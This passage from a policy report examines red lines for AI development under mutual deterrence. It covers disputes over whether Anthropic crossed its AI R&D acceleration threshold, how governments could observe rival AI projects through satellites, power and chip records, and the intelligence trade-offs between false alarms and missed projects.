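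All these measures are the companies' own. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company admits the industry has no standard method and that AI systems are evaluating work that AI produced. Outsiders cannot easily produce their own measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and propose other indicators, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. They also found no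 systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research AI performs.

### A dispute over whether Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic has set itself a threshold that resembles a red line. The company reaches it if its AI progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI itself rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to stronger security and closer internal monitoring. In autumn 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether the company had reached it.

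Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. The document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, which did not prove a sustained doubling. By early November, the company had said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

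METR then published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models. They estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

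The evidence is inconclusive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Because most of the tests have clear right answers, they may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

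No single event marked the acceleration, and people outside the company had little chance of noticing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear once METR added the internal models. A foreign government would have had to detect it without METR's access, and even METR could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed a numerical threshold.

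A numerical red line would also have to specify whether it refers to overall progress or to researchers' productivity. Cotra calculates that if overall progress doubles in speed while computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each, so that speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR has found such self-assessments unreliable in the past.

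Depending on the measure, in 2026 AI led a quarter of Anthropic's research, the company's pace of progress had doubled, or its researchers were ten times as fast. A treaty that banned a "tenfold acceleration" would apply to Anthropic if acceleration were measured by researchers' speed, but the company would fall far short of the threshold if it were measured by the pace of progress.

### Small steps and general abilities

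Abecassis expected this difficulty and compares it to "salami slicing", in which a state takes what it wants in pieces too small to justify a response. A rival that did not think the 1% in February was worth a conflict would have struggled to explain why the 26% in August was. The rival could demand zero work at AL5, which is a clear limit, but a developer could meet that demand by having a person sign off on decisions that AI had effectively made.

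He also objects that a better programming model is probably a better AI researcher, so a line that applied to research ability would have to apply to much commercial development too. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding flaws in software, so they could cross a capability line by accident. They can also improve a model after its main training, through further training or software that lets it use tools and work in many steps, so a model that passed inspection might cross the line months later. A state that relied on capability tests would therefore have to repeat them for as long as its rival used the model.

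Michael Mazarr has a more basic objection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. In areas such as biology and strategic decision-making, he thinks cause and effect are too complicated for great intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI does help, an advantage could take years to matter, because discoveries have to be tested and factories built. In his view, there may be no moment when one state suddenly gains decisive power over the others, and so no obvious moment to attack.

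The 2026 figures partly support Mazarr. OpenAI's agents were three times as successful at monitoring training runs as at writing code for serving models, and METR saw a steeper trend at Anthropic, not a sudden leap. But gradual progress can still produce a large lead if one side progresses twice as fast for long enough. Uneven progress could be dangerous too, since a state might fear a rival's advantage in cyberattack even if the rival had no advantage in biology. Mazarr acknowledges that governments might act on a mistaken belief in sudden superintelligence, and that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could change his assessment. If he is right, a recursion makes a poor red line, but states also have much less reason to threaten sabotage.

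### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never required precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws often use loose terms such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Tax law mostly avoids such terms, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unusually fragile.

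A vague threat of sabotage can discourage salami slicing, because a precise line, as in tax law, tells people exactly how far they can go. Suppose a state can automate its research in ten steps, each worth 2 to it, and would lose 40 if sabotaged. A further step is not worth taking if it raises the chance of sabotage by more than five percentage points. If a rival promises to attack only at the tenth step, the state can safely take nine. If the rival is vague, and the chance of sabotage rises by ten percentage points with every step after the fourth, the state will stop at the fourth.

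It works in this example because the rival can see how far the state has gone. If the rival can't tell the second step from the eighth, and sabotage is 30% likely whatever the state does, then taking another step adds no risk and the state may as well take all ten. A government can benefit from being vague about where it will act, but it still needs to know what its rival is doing.

A vague threat must also leave the target some options it knows are safe. In the example, the first four steps carry no risk. Governments also have a safe option when the threat concerns attacks on the power grid, because they all know how to avoid attacking it, and doing so is easy and looks nothing like an attack. A company that builds ordinary coding models, however, already works close to the suspected line and cannot move away from it without giving up valuable business. Courts hear both sides after the event,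 and people can learn roughly what counts as reasonable from earlier judgments. Under MAIM, the rival would judge the case itself, before any harm had occurred and with no precedent to guide either side.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that lines can be too vague. They reject "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a trigger because rivals would learn almost nothing from it. They want governments to keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments, and suggest that if talks fail, a state can use mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. Talks could provide the missing assurance if governments agreed on a list of activities that no one would attack, such as running consumer services. AI-assisted research would be harder to include, because it can turn into a recursion without any change of staff, buildings or equipment.

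### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres large enough for the most advanced AI. Governments could monitor either much more easily than what happens inside a laboratory, and would have more time to respond. States would also find these lines easier to obey, because a state knows whether it is building a chip factory.

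He acknowledges that his version of deterrence would prevent advanced AI development altogether and delay some of AI's benefits. The cloud programme and the coding model would both become violations. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, want most development to continue.

The cost also makes the threat less effective. In the earlier model of a state deciding whether to race, holding back cost nothing except the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose that it now also costs B, the ordinary benefits of AI that a racing state would keep. The state then holds back only if

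(h − f)L + K > (1 − hd)G + B.

With the numbers for the well-informed rival, the left side is 44 and the expected prize is 28, so deterrence fails once B exceeds 16. Drawing the line earlier should improve the rival's information. If the rival sabotaged every race and never attacked by mistake, the left side would rise to 50 and the expected prize would fall to 20, so deterrence would fail only once B exceeded 30. Better monitoring therefore makes up for some of the sacrifice, but a state that expected AI to transform its economy might still refuse.

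An early line would also do less about the chips that companies already have. METR found that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a rule that only stopped such growth from speeding up would not have prevented it. On Cotra's simple assumptions, halving the computing power available for experiments would reduce research output by only about 29%. Also halving the number of AI researchers a company could run would halve its output. Even then, a company whose researchers had become ten times as productive would produce more research than it did before that gain. To stop progress by limiting computing power, governments would have to make companies give up chips they already own as well as restrict new ones.

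Hendrycks and Khoja also see a place for earlier lines, but they would start with a line at the recursion, use the threat of sabotage to bring about inspections, and then agree on limits with a wider margin of safety. Until the inspections existed, states would have to rely on the line at the recursion, which is late and gradual, and which the laboratories themselves have trouble locating.

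## What an outside state can observe

A government that drew any of these red lines would have to monitor it from abroad. Outsiders can often estimate a project's capacity, or how much computing its machines could do. They have more trouble finding out its use, or what the machines are currently doing, and the capability of the models it produces. A rival could hope to check a limit on chips from a distance because it is a limit on capacity, but an intelligence recursion is a kind of use and could begin without changing how the data centre looks.

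| Evidence | What it mainly reveals | How early | How a state could hide or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Capacity | Often more than a year before a site opens | Small, buried or scattered sites |
| Electricity records | Capacity | When the site starts drawing power | Private generators, or a cover business with similar demand |
| Chip sales and smuggling records | Capacity | Before the chips are in use | Front companies, smuggling, rented computing |
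| Hiring and publications | Methods and interests | From a year or so before a model appears to months after | Silence, misleading papers |
| Released models | Capability, but only a minimum | After training has finished | Keeping the best model private |
| Intercepted communications | Use and plans | Possibly within days | Encryption, isolated networks, planted messages |
| Human sources | Use, plans and capability | Possibly within days | Vetting of staff, double agents |

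### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds large data centres and estimates their size. A search usually begins with a news report or a company announcement. The analysts then check satellite photographs for cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

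Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment gives away how much power they can draw. Epoch uses the formula

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The analysts estimate the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

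Based on manufacturers' specifications, this method could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch's predictions were 77% to 118% of reference values from other evidence, though Epoch had adjusted its model to fit some of that evidence. It thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the formula gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

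In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put Colossus 2 anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW, so the true order could easily be the reverse. But an error of this size hardly matters to a government deciding whether a rival has a very large data centre.

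Satellites also give early warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023 to June 2025, when one building was in operation. The analysts treated water vapour, parked cars and the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images as signs that buildings were running. Thermal images can confirm that a site is giving off heat, but Epoch's come from drones, which a foreign government could not openly fly over a rival's territory.

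None of these images shows the chips. Epoch AI has to infer them from what the owner is likely to have bought, and then calculates the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch's *AI data centers updates* lists a revision on 6 November 2026 that cut the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because the analysts had changed their view of which chips were inside. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. A week earlier, Epoch had changed the presumed owner of the chips at another Chinese site from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)".

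A site's owner can also replace old chips with better ones without altering the building much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The largest sites therefore get roughly 40% more computing per megawatt each year, and an estimate based on old assumptions about chips would soon be too low.

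Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest may be missing for reasons other than secrecy, because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, has examined the United States most closely, and uses only information that anyone can obtain or buy. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should be able to find more.

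### Electricity and chip records

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a steady rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A foreign government with access to a utility's records could look for this pattern, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories share it. American energy officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A rival government would probably have to steal the records, because utilities are unlikely to hand them over.

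A state might be able to power a secret site without using the public grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, and they note that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity on that scale.

Advanced chips are easier to count than megawatts because very few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a specific company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Sales records can show that a company is accumulating chips before it switches any of them on. These records are less reliable when smugglers or intermediaries are involved, and even perfect records would show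 only who bought the chips.

Companies can also rent computing power without buying chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and acquires, but do not know how much computing it rents from cloud companies. The providers do not publish the figure and apparently do not give it to the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Without one, a Chinese project could run undetected in an American data centre, because satellite images would not show who was renting the computing power.

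### How large a data centre a state could hide

The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are conspicuous because the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

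One estimate is that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. This threshold comes from a single small study by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out. They also use the chip records to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If better tracing accounted for most of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, about a million would still be missing, and that is the most a hidden cluster could contain.

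A government could put a data centre underground, where satellite images would show only the excavation and the equipment that released its heat. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suspects that China could be doing this beneath a military complex about ten times the size of the Pentagon, though he has no direct evidence of a data centre there. The complex shows signs of underground construction, and its official purpose would explain tight security whether or not it contained AI chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground facilities.

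*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, but that the expense would make sense only if secrecy were the main aim. Thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. The paper considers underwater microphones and robotic submarines more promising, particularly if governments agreed to allow them where someone might build such a site.

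The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could hide if it prepared to cheat on an agreement with the United States. According to a comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, its 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins, that both governments are competent, and that the United States obtains no unambiguous evidence of cheating in the meantime. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 1.2 million that Epoch's figures imply for Colossus 2. According to another comment, this figure does not yet account for detection. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

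Neither estimate covers how long a secret site would stay hidden. That depends on the chance of discovery each month, which people outside intelligence agencies can only guess because they don't know what the agencies can do. Suppose a site takes 20 months to build, about as long as Horinger's first building. If the chance of discovery is 2% a month, the builder has a two-in-three chance of finishing unnoticed, but at 10% a month this falls to about one in eight. People who disagree sharply about whether a data centre could be hidden may therefore differ by only a few percentage points in their estimates of the monthly chance of discovery.

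### Spreading a project over many sites

Developers normally train a model on chips that sit close together, because the chips have to exchange information constantly. Distributed training divides the work between distant sites. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small language models, the groups exchanged 500 times less data than usual without making the model worse.

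By 2025, companies were using distributed methods in two different settings. In May, the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose final stage of training ran on computers around the world. It was small by the standards of leading laboratories, and it started from a model that Alibaba had already trained. In November, Microsoft announced that it was linking its very large data centres in Georgia and Wisconsin to work on the same model. Both sites are visible in satellite images. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still listed training over slow connections among the trends that would make limits on computing power harder to enforce.

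To hide a project this way, a state would need many sites, each too small to attract attention. It could divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 buildings, each small enough to be cooled by supermarket equipment. But each building is another chance to make a mistake. If each had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, a rival would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that year. With 1,000 containers at the same risk, a rival would almost certainly find at least one.

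MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would probably need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and that no one could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. This argument assumes a treaty under which governments have already located most chips and protect whistleblowers. MAIM might operate without such a treaty, in which case technicians would have less reason to come forward and missing chips would be less likely to arouse suspicion.

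Arnold's article in AI Frontiers raises a different problem of dispersion, the number of laboratories a foreign intelligence service would have to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, and allied countries have more, such as Mistral in France. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI-assisted verification could help if development later becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that the necessary tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

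Current evidence favours Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The largest single sites are growing rapidly, which suggests that companies still see an advantage in keeping their chips together. Distributed training would matter more if better algorithms greatly reduced the number of chips a dangerous project needed.

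### What the machines are doing

A government that has found a data centre and counted its chips still has to work out what they are used for. Epoch notes that a site can run many jobs at once and that several users can share it. An Epoch table lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, which a photograph could not have shown.

Even the computing power used to train a model is an unreliable guide to its capability. Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less of it to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026.

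Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of progress. He wants governments to pay equal attention to new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, as well as energy and talent. His objection is sound, but acting on it would make the intelligence services' task much harder, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a few files.

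Companies sometimes reveal such advances in publications, but they choose what to share and may have reasons to exaggerate. The Chinese company Meituan, for example, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* had to consider whether this was technically plausible. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a laboratory may stop publishing only to keep its methods from competitors.

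Hiring can show where a company is heading before it has any results. A laboratory that recruited many specialists in automated research would deserve a closer look, but those specialists also build ordinary coding tools. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed AI agreements, only two of which include monitoring researchers' employment.

A released model gives much more direct evidence of capability. Foreign analysts can test it, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces), they can also run it on their own machines and modify it. The results show only the minimum that the developer can do, because it may have a better model that it uses internally, as Anthropic did when METR examined its pace of progress. The results also come only after training has finished.

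### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and competed with leading American systems. The release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. He attributes DeepSeek's success partly to better algorithms, and uses it to show how a government that watches only hardware can miss an important advance.

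Later evidence made the achievement look less sudden. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million was for the final training run of V3, the model from which R1 was built, calculated at the rental price of the chips. It left out earlier research and experiments. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the further cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. It also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory work.

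The company had access to far more hardware than those sums suggest. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. High-Flyer was also a leader in data-centre engineering, because trading firms can profit from getting information a few nanoseconds sooner.

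DeepSeek says it trained its models on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year. Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China between October 2022 and October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, so DeepSeek could have obtained many chips legally. But if it had also used H100s, which were never legal to sell to China, it would have had a reason to hide them. Allen asked whether DeepSeek had lied about which chips it used, but could not settle the question.

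The episode therefore supports only part of Arnold's argument. It shows that chip counts are a poor guide to what a skilled team can achieve, but much of the relevant evidence was public. The Financial Times had reported High-Flyer's chips, and DeepSeek had published its V3 paper about a month before R1 appeared, so American officials could have been less surprised without new ways of collecting intelligence. A military project that published nothing would be harder to notice.

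Since then, outsiders have learned a good deal about DeepSeek from human sources. In August 2026, someone leaked a transcript in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and how it trained its models. Tech Buzz China thought the leak important largely because Liang was so specific. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes Bloomberg's reports of a planned one-gigawatt site. Those reports relied on people familiar with the project and appeared more than a year before the site could open.

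### Spies and intercepted messages

Spies and intercepted messages are the most promising ways to learn what a project is doing. A foreign intelligence service that could read the internal records behind Anthropic's index of automated research could in principle make a similar estimate. An employee could also tell the service about an unreleased model or a plan to remove people from the research process.

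Such access may be easier to get than outsiders suppose. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", and Delaney doubts that American companies could stop China from following their technical progress. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national programme to build superintelligence would require, Gladstone AI warned that Chinese-made components could let Beijing spy on or sabotage American data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone AI thought that even the most advanced sites under construction were probably vulnerable to the theft or surveillance of their models.

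Arnold accepts that American laboratories are poorly secured, but he thinks espionage is itself dangerous. A spy who can find out how close a company is to superintelligence can often also steal what it has learned. The company's government cannot know which the spy intends, and will want to remove him either way. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalations.

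A state that could reliably steal copies of its rival's best models would have less need to sabotage them, while the rival would have a stronger reason to cut off its access. The two governments would find it hard to agree that some intrusions were acceptable, because an intruder who only reads documents can look the same as one preparing to steal a model or plant malicious code.

Arnold also expects states to answer espionage with deception. If China feared sabotage, it might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it was, perhaps with help from AI systems. This would be rational even though it would make the standoff less stable. Deception seems more likely in a government project, because a company that understated its progress would lose business and investment. The deception would also have to fit the physical evidence. China could plausibly understate how good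 an algorithm was, but it could hardly hide a one-gigawatt data centre.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect and flood the world with disinformation. AI may also make electronic communications less secure. The article concludes that human sources will become more important, because someone has to say which evidence is true. But recruiting a well-placed source can take years, so a government that suddenly became worried about a project might not have one.

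### Better security makes a project harder to read

If outsiders can observe a project mainly because its security is poor, every improvement in security makes deterrence harder. Delaney suggests that people who prefer a MAIM standoff to an American race should oppose "cybersecurity level 5", the level meant to keep out even the most capable states, so that rivals can see into one another's projects. Weaker security would also make cyberattacks more effective, and rivals would have less need for missiles.

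Leaving laboratories vulnerable to a rival's spies is an awkward policy to recommend. A weakness that lets in the Chinese intelligence services could also let in the Russian or North Korean ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which requires good security around the weights. A laboratory might keep out criminals while remaining open to a great power, but a great power that stole a model might then fail to protect its own copy. No government is likely to tell its companies to remain vulnerable to its main rival, and investors would also object.

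Security is also likely to improve when outsiders most want to observe a project. Anthropic has promised stronger security if AI doubles its pace of progress, and a government would probably insist on far more if it believed one of its companies was close to superintelligence. A rival that had been reading the company's internal messages would lose access near the start of an intelligence recursion, and could not tell whether the company had become more dangerous or had only tightened its security.

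A state could instead protect the weights while letting outsiders see, for example, how much computing goes into automated research. It would have to decide what to reveal and make that information believable, which is the purpose of inspections by consent. Without such inspections, a rival has only what it can learn without the state's consent, and for a well-protected project that may be little more than an estimate of its electricity supply.

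### What the United States and China can see of each other

China can probably observe American AI projects better than the United States can observe Chinese ones. Arnold points to the poor security of American laboratories and to how freely people can work and travel in an open society. American local governments also put many building and air-quality permits online. Arnold expects American spies to have a harder time getting inside Chinese projects. The Chinese state can monitor people much more closely, and China's leading AI companies have close ties to the government and are legally required to help it when asked.

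The United States has some advantages. Several leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so American analysts can measure what those models can do. Satellites can also observe Chinese sites, although substations there are often inside buildings, which hides one of the features that Epoch looks for. Chinese officials publish some useful information too. In September 2026, for example, a local government announced that another building at Huawei's Horinger site had passed an important step towards opening.

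American agencies may not be taking full advantage of these opportunities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that they improve how they collect and analyse intelligence on foreign AI development. The case of DeepSeek showed that their analysis can be weaker than their collection.

The threat of sabotage deters a state more when the rival making it can observe that state's AI projects well. In the earlier model, only the well-informed rival deterred a state from racing. If China can follow American research closely while the United States can see mainly buildings and released models, the threat will restrain American projects more than Chinese ones. American companies could reduce this imbalance by tightening their security, but then neither government would be well informed. China could widen it just as easily if its companies stopped publishing their best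 models. The United States would then lose its most direct evidence of what Chinese AI can do, while satellite pictures would look the same.

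## False alarms, missed projects and the time to respond

A government that watches a rival's AI research from outside can raise a false alarm by judging a harmless project dangerous, or it can miss a dangerous project. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, in AI Frontiers, American officials wrongly treat chips for a Chinese cloud service as a sign that China is surging ahead. They then activate their sabotage plans, or the plans activate automatically if the officials had set them to. In his example of a missed project, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

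### The trade-off between the two errors

Every government has to decide how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. If it demands more, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous projects. The table shows this for a government that assesses 1,000 foreign projects, 50 of them dangerous. The numbers here and in the examples that follow are invented for illustration.

| Standard of evidence | Dangerous projects found | Dangerous projects missed | False alarms |
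|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Medium | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Loose | 48 | 2 | 190 |

The government has the same evidence in all three rows. If it moves from the medium standard to the loose one, it finds three more dangerous projects but doubles its false alarms. It can reduce both missed projects and false alarms only by getting better evidence, for example from an inspector or a well-placed spy.

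The best standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an attack on a harmless project counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed project counts as 10, the total harm is 210 under both the strict and loose standards and 145 under the medium one. If a missed project counts as 100, the loose standard has the lowest total, at 390 compared with 595 for the medium one. A government that fears superintelligence enough can therefore serve its own interests by choosing the loose standard, even though this means attacking 190 harmless projects.

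### How much a warning proves

Now suppose the government is worried about one rival. It starts with a 5% belief that the rival has a dangerous project. Under the medium standard, a dangerous project produces a warning 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a warning is right is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 32%.

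The warning is probably wrong because harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The government may still attack. If p is the chance that the project is dangerous, and missing a dangerous project is ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, then attacking is the better choice when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 9%. The chance after a warning is 32%, well above that threshold, so a government following this rule would attack even though about two in three such warnings are wrong.

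| Belief before the warning | Chance that the warning is right | Attacking pays if a miss costs more than this multiple of a mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 11 |
| 5% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.11 |

A government that begins with a 5% suspicion should hold back if it thinks a mistaken attack would be about as bad as a missed project. It might well think so if the rival had nuclear weapons and could respond to a mistaken attack catastrophically. If it thought a missed project would be 100 times as bad as a mistaken attack, it would attack at any probability above 1%. A government with that view and an initial suspicion of 20% would attack even without a warning, because the lack of one would lower its estimate only to about 3%.

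The calculation assumes that sabotage works and that attacking a dangerous project causes no loss. If an attack always causes a loss of 1, whatever its target, and has only a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 10, it is justified only when the probability that the project is dangerous exceeds 33%. The same warning is then no longer enough to justify an attack. Anyone who expects sabotage only to delay a project should want much stronger evidence before attacking.

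Successful deterrence also makes warnings less reliable. If the threat persuades most states to hold back, the deterrer's estimate, before any warning, of the chance that a rival is racing might fall from 5% to 1%. Only 8% of warnings would then be right, just below the 9% threshold for acting on them. The deterrer would do better to ignore them, and a rival that realised this could start to race.

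### Iraq and the Soviet biological weapons programme

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

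Much of the evidence had an innocent explanation or a poor source. Most of the agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were for rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Afterwards, analysts were quick to assume that Iraq was hiding something.

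Saddam Hussein had also made it hard to tell that he no longer had the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to think he might still have them. An AI company could similarly seem more advanced than it is by exaggerating its progress to attract investors.

The Iraq case applies to AI because chips, like the tubes, have harmless uses, and because an analyst who expects concealment can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of it. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a mistaken attack looked much less risky than one on the United States or China would. Better information might not have prevented the invasion. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active weapons programme by the time the invasion began.

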